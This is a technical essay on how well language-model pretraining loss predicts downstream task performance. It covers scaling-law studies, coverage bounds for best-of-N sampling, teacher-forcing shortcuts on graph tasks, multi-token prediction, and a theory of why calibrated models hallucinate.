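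Yizhou Liu offers a possible explanation in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026). He conjectures that widening a network and deepening it may lower the loss by the same amount, but that the wider network may be better at recalling knowledge and the deeper one at reasoning. He gives no experiment that tests this. He regards a low loss as necessary for good performance but perhaps not sufficient.

Experiments on sparse mixture-of-experts models come closer to testing whether the average loss predicts task scores. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can store far more parameters than it uses at any one step. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that error on most downstream tasks followed pretraining loss closely, however sparse the model was. On some tasks, though, sparser models did worse than denser ones with a similar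 loss. The paper suggests this may be because sparser models do less computation when they answer.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) examined the exception more closely by varying the total number of experts while keeping the number of active experts fixed. On TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, task loss fell along with pretraining loss. On reasoning tasks, adding experts beyond some number continued to lower the pretraining loss but raised the task loss. Models with more active parameters could go further before this happened, and their best results were better.

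Oh and Linzen credit models' lead over human readers to memory for names and facts, which may also matter here because it helps with trivia questions. Solving a mathematics problem uses the part of the network that is active at each step, and extra storage doesn't add to that part. If this explanation is right, a sparse design lowers the average loss mainly on tokens that a proof doesn't depend on. The experiments are consistent with it but didn't measure the loss token by token.

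### When to trust the loss

In every study where a single curve linked loss to scores, the models had similar architectures and were trained on the same text or variations of it. Most of these studies also averaged scores across tests or chose fairly easy tests. These conditions are quite restrictive, because a developer choosing between two datasets or two designs is changing either the text or the architecture.

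It helps to measure the loss on text that resembles the task. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter base model, describes how the model's developers learned this. They had used the loss on held-out training documents to choose a batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes before each update. To check this choice, they trained one model with the recommended batch size and another with half of it, each on two trillion tokens. The model with the smaller batch averaged 64.44% across their benchmarks and the other averaged 63.98%, a narrow margin but one that contradicted the loss-based recommendation.

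So they ranked models by loss and by benchmark score and compared the rankings. With the loss on held-out training documents, the agreement was only 42%. They then tried other texts:

| Text on which the developers measured the loss | Agreement with the benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web documents from relevant fields | 87% |
| Data from benchmarks | 93% |
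| Selected code | 94% |

The last figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the developers had selected the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks. Measuring loss on benchmark data is also close to running the benchmark itself. The 87% for web documents is perhaps the most useful number, since it suggests that loss on well-chosen ordinary text can predict task scores well.

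Many separate losses predict task scores better than their average does. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicted accuracy on 14 benchmarks with low error, but it needed the losses on more than 200 separate collections of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to forecast a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, this was 44% better than fitting a standard S-shaped curve to the average loss. Some of the advantage may come from the more flexible method, but the paper also reports better forecasts than earlier methods that relied on the average. Averaging the per-token losses evidently discards information about valued skills.

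The same paper warns that as models grow, scores on some tasks rise steadily, while others level off or get worse. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of scaling laws for downstream tasks extrapolate reliably. An average over many tasks hides these differences, much as the average loss hides differences between tokens. The task average is a reasonable guide to general ability, but it is a poor way to predict whether the next model will get drug doses right.

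Forecasting the loss first and then converting it to a score may add error. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared these two-step forecasts with curves that predict accuracy directly from training computation. The direct curves kept their average error below 10% over a wider range of cases, while the two-step forecasts depended more on which models the researchers had used to fit them. This is somewhat at odds with *Hinted Scaling Laws*, which calls curves fitted directly to accuracy unreliable. The disagreement may be due to the tests used, since a direct curve has little signal to fit until models start getting answers right.

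When two models of different sizes share a design and a training corpus, the loss is probably enough to predict which will have the higher average score on routine tests. It is much weaker evidence for comparing a dense network with a sparse one, or models that will go on to post-training, on a single task that depends on a few tokens. In those cases a developer has to test the models on the task itself, with enough questions to detect a success rate of 1%.

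## What a low loss guarantees about finding correct answers

Experiments can show that loss and test scores moved together in the models tested, while a proof can show under what assumptions they must move together.

### Early guarantees for classification and skills

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, proved a result about classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. A language model can do this by completing a sentence. The user adds "This movie is" after the review and compares the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring". The theory applies to "natural" tasks, meaning those that a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities would solve well. If a model's loss is $\epsilon$ nats per token above the entropy floor, its classification loss (a standard stand-in for the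 error rate) is at most

$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the classification loss that would remain with perfect next-word probabilities, $B$ limits the weight on any single word, and $\gamma$ is roughly the share of the training corpus that resembles the task.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0, $B$ is 1 and the excess loss is 0.01 nats. If the corpus contained only film reviews, the bound would be 0.14. If one text in a thousand is a film review, the bound is 4.5, which is useless, because a classifier that ignores the review gets 1 on a common version of this measure. The bound is weak because it allows for the worst case, in which all of the excess loss falls on film reviews and is a thousand times the average there. Saunshi and colleagues expect real errors to be spread more evenly, and they prove a stronger bound for that case. But the objection to equal weights casts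 doubt on how evenly a model's errors are spread.

They also checked whether judging reviews is a natural task. A simple classifier using a small GPT-2 model's probabilities for at most 30 chosen words correctly classified 82.6% of sentences from film reviews, compared with 87.5% when it used the model's internal features. The premise therefore seems reasonable for sentiment, though writing a proof is much harder to reduce to a choice between a few words.

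*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* tries to cover language skills in general, starting from the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers are certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy floor for the question "Who feared violence?" is zero. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats on the answer, all of it in excess of the floor. In the scaling law the paper uses, the floor is 1.61 nats per token, and making both the model and its training text ten times larger roughly halves the excess. If the excess consists of misunderstandings, a small fall in the total loss can therefore remove about half of them.

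The theory assumes that they are. It considers hypothetical multiple-choice questions of this kind, called cloze questions, added to passages of text. It assumes that the model's average loss on these questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss on ordinary text, and that each passage requires a random combination of skills. Together with the scaling law, these assumptions imply that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. With 10,000 skills there are over 400 trillion combinations of four, far more than any training corpus could contain. A model competent at even a tenth of them must therefore have learned combinations that were not in its training data.

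This would be a strong answer to the worry about rare skills, but it depends mainly on the first assumption. Excess loss also comes from harmless habits, such as using too many commas. The paper proves that some set of questions tracks the excess loss, but it calls those questions fairly artificial, since they ask which of two lists contains the next word. The assumption also concerns an average over all passages, so a model could fail every question about one rare drug without noticeably changing that average.

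### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study complete written answers and ask only for coverage, not for a correct first attempt. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ answers to a question, and a scoring rule picks the best. Whether this works depends on what they call the coverage profile,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \geq N\right],$$

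where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the source of the training data answers question $x$ with $y$, and $\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for the same answer. The question and the answer both come from the source. The coverage profile is thus the share of the source's answers that the source favours over the model by a factor of $N$ or more. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

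Suppose the source produces a certain proof 20% of the time. If the model produces it 1% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 20, and 100 samples have a 63% chance of including the proof. If the model produces it one time in a million, the ratio is 200,000, and 100 samples will almost certainly miss it. Best-of-$N$ sampling can compensate when the model's probability of a good answer is too low by a factor well below $N$, but not when the factor is much larger than $N$.

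The loss is related to the same ratio through the KL divergence of the model from the source, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\hat{\pi})$ over the source's answers. The coverage profile describes the tail of the same quantity: it is the share of answers for which the logarithm is at least $\log N$. Two models can therefore have the same KL divergence and very different coverage profiles. In the following invented example, every question has one right answer, which the source always gives.

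| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 13.5% on every question | nearly 100% on 80% of questions, 0.0045% on the rest |
| KL divergence, in nats per answer | 2 | 2 |
| Coverage profile at N = 1,000 | 0 | 20% |
| Questions solved with 1 sample | 14% | 80% |
| Questions solved with 10 samples | 77% | 80% |
| Questions solved with 1,000 samples | over 99.9% | 81% |

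The loss doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B, although B is the better assistant if users see only one answer and A is far better if somebody can check a thousand.

Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is enough for best-of-N sampling to succeed. For example, if a model's coverage profile relative to an expert's answers is 5% at 100, the best of about 920 samples will fall at most six percentage points short of the expert's success rate. They also call good coverage necessary, but in a weaker sense. For any model, they construct a way of marking answers under which best-of-N sampling falls short by at least half of the coverage profile at $2N$. This marking scheme accepts only answers that the model produces far less often than the expert does. Real tasks often accept other answers too. A model that produces only one of two common proofs of a theorem has a poor coverage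 profile, but it will pass an exam that accepts either.

### From the loss to a number of samples

Few answers can have a very high ratio if the average is low, so the KL divergence limits the coverage profile. For $N$ of at least $e$ (about 2.7), Chen and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \leq \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log(N/e)}.$$

With a KL divergence of 2 nats over the whole answer and $N = 1{,}000$, the right side is 2 divided by 5.9, or 0.34, so the model can miss at most about a third of the source's answers. Model B misses 20%, which is fairly close to the bound, and the bound is nearly exact for some other pairs of source and model.

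Turned around, the bound gives the number of samples that is enough to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, provided that the source itself answers correctly reasonably often:

$$N \approx \exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For a KL divergence of 2 nats and an error of 0.1, this is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million samples. Halving the error to 0.05 squares the number to about $2.4 \times 10^{17}$.

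Longer answers make this much worse, because the KL divergence in these formulas is a sum over all the tokens of the answer. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token has a KL divergence of 2 nats on a 200-token answer and 20 nats on a 2,000-token one. For the longer answer, the bound at 1,000 samples is 3.4, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 1. The number of samples for an error of 0.1 becomes $e^{200}$, which has 87 digits. These formulas therefore guarantee almost nothing about a long proof, even when the loss per token is very good.

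The numbers are enormous because the bound is derived from the loss. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage directly, as the average number of samples needed to get a best possible answer. Best-of-N sampling then fails with probability at most that average divided by $N$, so if the average is 6, 60 samples fail at most 10% of the time. A developer who can measure how often a model succeeds doesn't need the bound based on the loss.

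### Why training does better than the bound

The bound holds for any model, however it was made. Chen and colleagues' main result is about models chosen by maximum likelihood, which means picking the model that gives the training text the highest probability, or equivalently, the lowest next-token loss. They prove that such models can have good coverage even when their KL divergence is huge.

For example, suppose writers answer a question with "no" 999 times in 1,000 and with "yes" once. If a model trains on 500 of their answers, there is a 61% chance that none of them is a "yes". In that case, a model that copies the frequencies in its training data gives "yes" a probability of zero, and its KL divergence is infinite. But its coverage profile is only 0.1%, because only one answer in 1,000 is a "yes". The KL divergence depends on how badly the model underestimates an answer's probability,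 whereas the coverage profile measures only how often it does so by more than a factor of $N$.

The general proof works by contradiction. Suppose training produced a model that fails to cover 5% of the source's answers at $N = 1{,}000$. In a large training set, the source would then give about 5% of the answers at least 1,000 times the probability the model gives them. Each of these answers adds at least 6.9 nats to the model's loss compared with the source's, or about 0.35 nats per answer over the whole set. Fitting accidents of the training data may offset some of this, but with enough data this effect is too small to make up the difference. The source's own distribution would then have had a lower loss, so training would not have chosen the model. The argument relies only on each uncovered answer adding at least 6.9 nats, so it holds even if a long answer adds hundreds.

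The resulting bound, up to a constant factor, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log R(\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\log R(c\log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training answers, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $c$ is a constant. $R(\alpha)$ measures how varied the available models are. It is the number of representatives needed for every model to be within $\alpha$ of one of them in the log-probability of every answer. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, and going from 100 samples to 10,000 halves it. The second term allows for answers like the "yes", which were too rare in the data to learn. Answer length doesn't appear explicitly, though $R$ can grow with length when the models are very varied.

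For a simplified language model whose internal features are fixed, Chen and colleagues replace the answer's length in the bound with roughly the number of tokens that stay uncertain given the preceding text. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are uncertain, the bound behaves much as it would for a 20-token answer. They call these tokens "pivotal", but a token can be uncertain without being critical, as in a harmless choice between synonyms.

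An experiment on finding paths through graphs supports the claim about length. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers of nodes between the start and the target. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. Another 5% had many valid paths, but the training data contained just one of them, chosen by a rule that the models failed to learn. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to the path length, but the coverage profile was about the same for all three lengths. Each additional layer increased the loss on the graphs the models couldn't solve but didn't make those graphs more common.

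That is encouraging for the average question, but the models still failed to learn the hardest rule. A coverage profile of 5% can mean that a model is slightly weak on every kind of question, or that it always fails on one kind that makes up 5% of questions. If people care most about that kind, a good profile doesn't show that the model does well on what they value. Coverage describes the tail of the errors better than the loss does, but like the loss, it weights each question by its frequency.

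The main theorem also describes the best-fitting model, which the usual training procedure may not find. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the simplified model with fixed features, plain gradient descent can give coverage that gets worse with length, and that rescaling the gradients removes the problem. They suspect, but haven't proved, that the Adam optimiser, which also helps with infrequent words, has a similar benefit.

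### When the loss improves and coverage gets worse

In a second graph experiment, the models' coverage got worse while their loss kept improving. Each graph had eight layers of four nodes between the start and the target. In six layers only one node led onwards, and in the other two an even-numbered and an odd-numbered node both did, so there were four valid paths. The training data contained one path per graph. At the two layers with a choice, this path took the node that matched the layer number in being even or odd in 90% of graphs, and the other node in the remaining 10%. A complicated calculation on the graph would have revealed which rule applied, but the models couldn't learn it in the training time they had.

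The researchers first trained a small transformer on a mixture in which both rules were equally common, then trained it further on the 90/10 mixture. During this second stage, the KL divergence fell steadily. The coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, as the model traded performance on the rarer rule for better performance on the common one. The checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best coverage came from the middle of training.

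The arithmetic is simple if we assume that the model knows both rules and can only guess which applies.

| Probability the model gives to the common and the rare rule | KL divergence, in nats | Paths right with 1 sample | Paths right with 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

Training on the loss moves the model from the first row to the second. This halves the KL divergence and makes the first answer much better, but it also makes it about ten times as likely that all eight attempts will fail. The optimisation has worked correctly, since 90/10 is the best possible guess for a model that can't tell the graphs apart. The loss falls as the model's probabilities get closer to how common each rule is, but best-of-N sampling works better when both rules remain likely to be sampled.

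This experiment used a small network and an artificial task, and the decline happened in the second stage of training. Chen and colleagues also cite a separate 2025 study, led by Feng Chen, as evidence that Pass@N can get worse as training continues. Across the checkpoints in their own experiment, the KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted Pass@N about equally well when $N$ was small, but the coverage profile predicted it better when $N$ was large.

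Developers can't measure the coverage profile directly, because nobody knows the probabilities with which people write answers. The paper instead proposes a tournament between checkpoints. The developer compares each checkpoint with every other one, counting the held-out answers to which the other gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, the tournament picked checkpoints with better Pass@N than picking the lowest KL divergence did.

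The experiment also violated the main theorem's assumption that one of the available models matches the source exactly. Real models are too small for that, and an appendix to the paper proves that maximum likelihood can then choose a model with poor coverage even when one with good coverage is available. Suppose one question in a thousand is rare. One model has an excess loss of 0.01 nats on common questions and is perfect on the rare one. A second is perfect on common questions but gives the right answer to the rare one a probability 1,000 times too low. The first has an average excess loss of about 0.010 nats and the second only 0.007, so training selects the second. This is the most precise form of the equal-weights objection, because training selects a model that almost never produces the rare answer in return for an improvement on common questions that no user would notice.

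### What the training text must already contain

All these results compare the model with the source of its training data. They apply to correct answers only if the source gives correct answers with reasonable probability, which Chen and colleagues state as a premise. If the source is right 10% of the time, a coverage profile of 1% relative to the source allows an error of up to 10% on the task, and it takes ten times as many samples as it would if the source were always right. If the source is right only 0.1% of the time, keeping the error to the same 10% requires a coverage profile of 0.01% and a thousand times as many samples.

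How much a low loss guarantees on tasks that few people can do depends on who writes about them. When many people attempt a task and nearly all fail, as with amateur proofs of famous conjectures, correct answers are a tiny share of the text and the guarantee is very weak. When only specialists write about a question, most of the answers may be right, but the question is rare, so a model can fail on it completely with little effect on the loss or the coverage profile. The theory also assumes that questions are as common in pretraining as in later use. Dropping that assumption adds a penalty for the mismatch, similar to $\gamma$ in the theorem about film reviews.

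The theorems guarantee nothing about a problem that nobody has solved if the source would almost never produce a solution. A model might still solve it. The solution may combine familiar steps in a new way, and the theory of skill combinations suggests that large models can do this, though the tests of that theory use questions that people find easy. A long solution can also be very improbable even when every step is ordinary, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. The theorems' requirement is easier to meet when only the final answer has to be right, because many routes may lead to it.

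Low initial coverage also limits later training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that models never learned a target behaviour from rewards for complete success if they gave it too little probability at the start. Good initial coverage doesn't guarantee success either. Huang and colleagues prove that a basic reinforcement-learning method can drive the probability of the best answers almost to zero while the average reward rises. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) links the accuracy of next-token prediction to the plausibility of what a model writes after a simplified form of post-training. However, a plausible answer can still be wrong, and the analysis takes errors in the estimated rewards as given.

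Even perfect coverage is useful only if somebody can recognise a good answer. The theory of best-of-N sampling assumes a score that identifies good answers without error. A programmer can run a thousand candidate programs against a set of tests and keep one that passes. A doctor who gets a thousand suggested doses for a rare drug has no such test, and may have to look up the right dose to choose among them.

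## Failures that a low average loss can hide

The main guarantees about coverage apply to the model that fits the training text best. But training can produce a model that predicts nearly every token of an answer correctly and gets the deciding one wrong. Researchers have described several ways this can happen, only some of which result from giving all tokens equal weight.

### A shortcut through the revealed answer

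Under teacher forcing, a model learns to predict each token of an answer given the correct earlier tokens. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task in which seeing those earlier tokens harms learning. The model has to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a goal at the end of one of its several arms. The prompt lists all the graph's connections in random order, then names the centre and the goal.

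Suppose the centre is 7, one arm runs 7→3→9→4, the other runs 7→8→2→6, and the goal is 6. The right answer is "7, 8, 2, 6". In training, the model learns its tokens in very different ways:

1. To predict "2", it receives "7, 8" and only has to find the connection that starts at 8.
2. To predict "6", it receives "7, 8, 2" and can do the same with the connection that starts at 2.
3. To predict "8", it receives only "7", which leads to both 3 and 8. It has to trace the path back from the goal, from 6 to 2 to 8.

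The lookup in the first two steps is easy to learn. Once the model has learned it, the tokens it predicts this way have almost no loss and so almost no gradient, and they no longer help it learn to find the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The first choice still has a large gradient, but the model can't easily learn from it. Tracing the path back takes several operations in a row, and a model that gets most of them right guesses no better than one that gets none right. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find the one correct combination out of 100,000 with no sign that it was getting closer.

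A model that follows connections perfectly but guesses which of two arms to take has a loss of 0.69 nats on that first choice and almost none elsewhere. On a path of 20 nodes, its loss averages only 0.035 nats per token, yet it gets half of the problems wrong.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a large GPT-2 model that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on 200,000 examples of each kind of graph.

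| Arms and nodes per path | Guessing an arm | Normal training | Path written backwards | No answer tokens revealed | Trained on the first choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 50.2 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 18.9 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

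With normal training, the model does no better than guessing. Writing the path backwards makes the task easy, because every node then has only one possible predecessor. In the fifth column, the researchers replaced the revealed answer with meaningless filler, which removed the shortcut. This "teacherless" training worked on some graphs, but on others the model couldn't even fit its training examples. With this method, a small transformer trained from scratch solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba, a different type of network, solved none.

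They also tested for the shortcut directly by giving trained models a randomly chosen first node. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models followed that node's arm to its end at least 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

The last column is the most relevant to equal weights. Training on the first choice alone amounts to giving the critical token all the weight, and the model still only guessed. The failure therefore comes from the true prefixes rather than the weights. Those prefixes make the other tokens so easy to predict that the model doesn't learn the search from them. The type of network isn't the main cause either, since Mamba also failed under normal training.

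### How far the failure extends

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist has to plan the explanation of a betrayal before writing the betrayal, but a model in training is given the betrayal and can predict the explanation from it. They conjectured that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then force a resolution. They didn't test this, and they said it was unclear whether the failure affected ordinary text.

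Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls the broader claim unfounded, or at least extremely limited. He confirmed that small models fail at the original task, even on graphs with nine nodes, but found several minor changes that let models learn it with teacher forcing. One was to let the target be any node on the correct arm, not just the last one. If the target is next to the centre, the answer is obvious, and if it is one node further out, the model has to trace back only one step. The model can build up the full search from these easier versions, even though the shortcut is still available. Training on paths of different lengths worked for the same reason.

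Frydenlund thinks the task is hard because it is so minimal that it contains no easier subtasks. This resembles the odd-or-even puzzle that Michaud and colleagues' networks learned only after practising its parts. Natural text usually contains easy and hard versions of the same skill, so the failure is probably milder there. However, none of Frydenlund's fixes kept working as the graphs grew, and he tried no graphs with more than five arms.

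Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, found that ordinary left-to-right models can learn even the original task perfectly if they get enough examples. The models learned far faster when the loss covered both the list of connections in the prompt and the answer path than when it covered only the path. Although the list is largely random, predicting it may have sped up learning by making the models represent the structure of the graph.

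The researchers compared these models with diffusion language models, which start from a blank answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. The diffusion models filled in the path backwards from the goal. As the graphs grew, the number of examples these models needed rose much more slowly than the number left-to-right models needed. When both kinds of model had to predict only the deciding node, they needed similar numbers of examples. Left-to-right order is therefore part of the problem, at least on tasks that are easier backwards.

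### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the true prefixes but makes the model look past the next token. At each position, the network has $k$ outputs, called heads, and each predicts a different future token from the same preceding text. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j(y_{i+j}\mid y_1,\dots,y_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of positions and $p_j$ is the probability from head $j$. With $k=1$, this is ordinary training. In the star graph, the second head has to predict the second node on the path before the model receives the first, so looking up a single connection is no longer enough.

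Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models on graphs with two arms and five nodes per path. With half a million examples, models trained to predict the next two tokens reached 100% accuracy, while those given ordinary next-token training stayed at 50%. All the models wrote their answers one token at a time using only the first output head, so the gain came from training.

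They also tried trees that branch at every intermediate node, where the shortcut doesn't work. Ordinary training made progress there, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so removing the shortcut can't be its only benefit. The researchers prove that, in a simplified two-layer network, the second head gives the first layer its own training signal. The first layer learns to find the goal, and the second learns to find the node that leads to it.

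Accuracy on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 28.2% with two-token prediction and 87.5% with seven-token prediction. Accuracy on Countdown, where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, rose much less, from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Results on ordinary language are more modest. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), by Gloeckle and colleagues, reports on models with seven billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. On standard language tests, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four slightly lowered the average score. Both versions summarised slightly better than models trained the ordinary way. Developers have adopted the method anyway. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and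 MiMo, two large Chinese models, among those pretrained with it. One attraction is that a model drafting several tokens at once can write faster.

A more recent approach is to predict a summary of the coming text instead of its exact tokens. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes one such method, future summary prediction, whose target is either the unordered set of words that will appear or features from a second model that reads the text backwards. It notes that multi-token prediction has had limited benefit for smaller models. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and Kallini (2026) take their targets from the model's own internal states, which adds at most 1% to its parameters. They report gains in planning, coding and reasoning similar to those from multi-token prediction, with less harm to general language ability.

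However, *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) found that models trained only to predict the next token already contain a lot of information about later ones. This would be expected if some planning helps predict natural text, and it may be why the extra heads help less on natural text than on puzzles.

### Original answers

Some tasks have many good answers, and a model can fail at them by repeating the same few. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question, because it determines which two things the question can connect.

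In the simplest version of the task, the model learns a hidden network of parents and children from examples that list two siblings followed by their parent. It then has to produce new examples. The score is the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. If 600 of 1,000 outputs are valid, but 350 of those are copied from the training data and another 50 are repeats, the score is 20%.

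On this task and three others, a two-billion-parameter model scored higher with teacherless training than with next-token training, and it copied less from its training data. This failure is milder than the one on the star graph, because next-token training still learns the tasks, though less well. But it appears even when the model has to plan only two tokens ahead, and some of the tasks would be hard with any ordering of the tokens. The researchers argue that next-token training does worse because it rewards local patterns over the structure of the whole example. Giving the punchline more weight would presumably help little, since the preceding words already make it easy to predict.

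They also found that originality depends on where the randomness comes from. A model usually produces varied answers by sampling each token at random. When the researchers instead put a random string before every training example, the model produced varied answers even when it always chose the most likely token. They suggest that settling on one idea at the start is easier than keeping track of many possible ideas at every token.

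### Compounding errors

Probably the best-known objection to next-token prediction concerns how models write, not how they learn. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that small errors accumulate. If every token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens contains no error is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a 1% error rate over 200 tokens, which leaves only a 13% chance of a flawless answer.

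Like the earlier calculation with 20 critical tokens, the formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every position. Using it to estimate success also assumes that any departure from one correct text makes the answer wrong, although most sentences have many acceptable wordings. The formula also ignores correction. If the model detects and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of a correct 200-token answer rises to 82%. At 2,000 tokens the chance is back to about 13%, so repairing a fixed share of errors only postpones the decline. A model that can check the finished answer and start again can do better, because it can also catch errors it missed along the way.

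Bachmann and Nagarajan treat compounding errors as separate from the failure of teacher forcing. Their star-graph models go wrong at the first step, before errors can accumulate. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, accuracy hardly fell even on paths of 40 nodes. The researchers conclude that a program that checks for errors and backtracks could fix compounding errors but could not supply a plan the model never learned.

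That seems too strong for the star graph itself. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over two arms, ten attempts will include the right path 99.9% of the time, and it is easy to check whether a path reaches the goal. But a problem with 20 such choices in a row would take about a million attempts.

Errors compound mainly because the model writes token by token without revising. Training only on correct prefixes makes this worse, because the model gets little practice at continuing after its own mistakes. Giving critical tokens more weight in the loss could lower the error rate $e$ on those tokens, but it wouldn't teach the model to recover from mistakes.

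### Rare facts and the cost of calibration

When asked for researcher Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good predictor of text should be expected to make errors like this, called hallucinations.

A calibrated predictor assigns events probabilities that match how often they happen, like a forecaster whose "30% chance of rain" days are rainy 30% of the time. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the birthday of someone who isn't in its training data. Such sentences almost always give a date rather than "I don't know", so the model minimizes its loss by spreading its probability over the possible dates, as a calibrated predictor would. When it generates such a sentence itself, it produces one of those dates, which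 is almost certainly wrong.

The theory makes this precise by comparing writing with judging. Suppose somebody has to sort statements into valid ones and errors, using only the probability the model gives each statement, and half of the statements are of each kind. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. When nothing distinguishes a person's true birthday from the 364 other dates, the misclassification rate is close to one half, so the error rate is close to one. Ordinary training keeps $\delta$ small because, if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities up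 or down would lower the loss.

They also estimate how often the model will be in this position, using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthday never appeared. A calibrated model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, corrections for chance and lucky guesses lower the exact bound to about 18% minus $\delta$.

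Putting more weight on birthdays wouldn't solve this, because the model may already have memorised every birthday it saw, and the missing facts aren't in the text. The failure comes from the data together with the aim of matching it, so the result applies to any method that fits the distribution of the text, even one that doesn't use true prefixes or predict one token at a time.

A model can avoid hallucinating if it doesn't have to be calibrated. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a badly calibrated predictor of text. Extra weight on "I don't know" would push a model toward this behavior. It would distort the probabilities, as the extra weight on "Kenya" did in the earlier example, but here the distortion might be useful.

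The theory assumes that the training text has no errors and that the facts follow no pattern, so it doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute others to models that are poorly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", mainly because the word reaches the model as the four tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

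### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than no answer.

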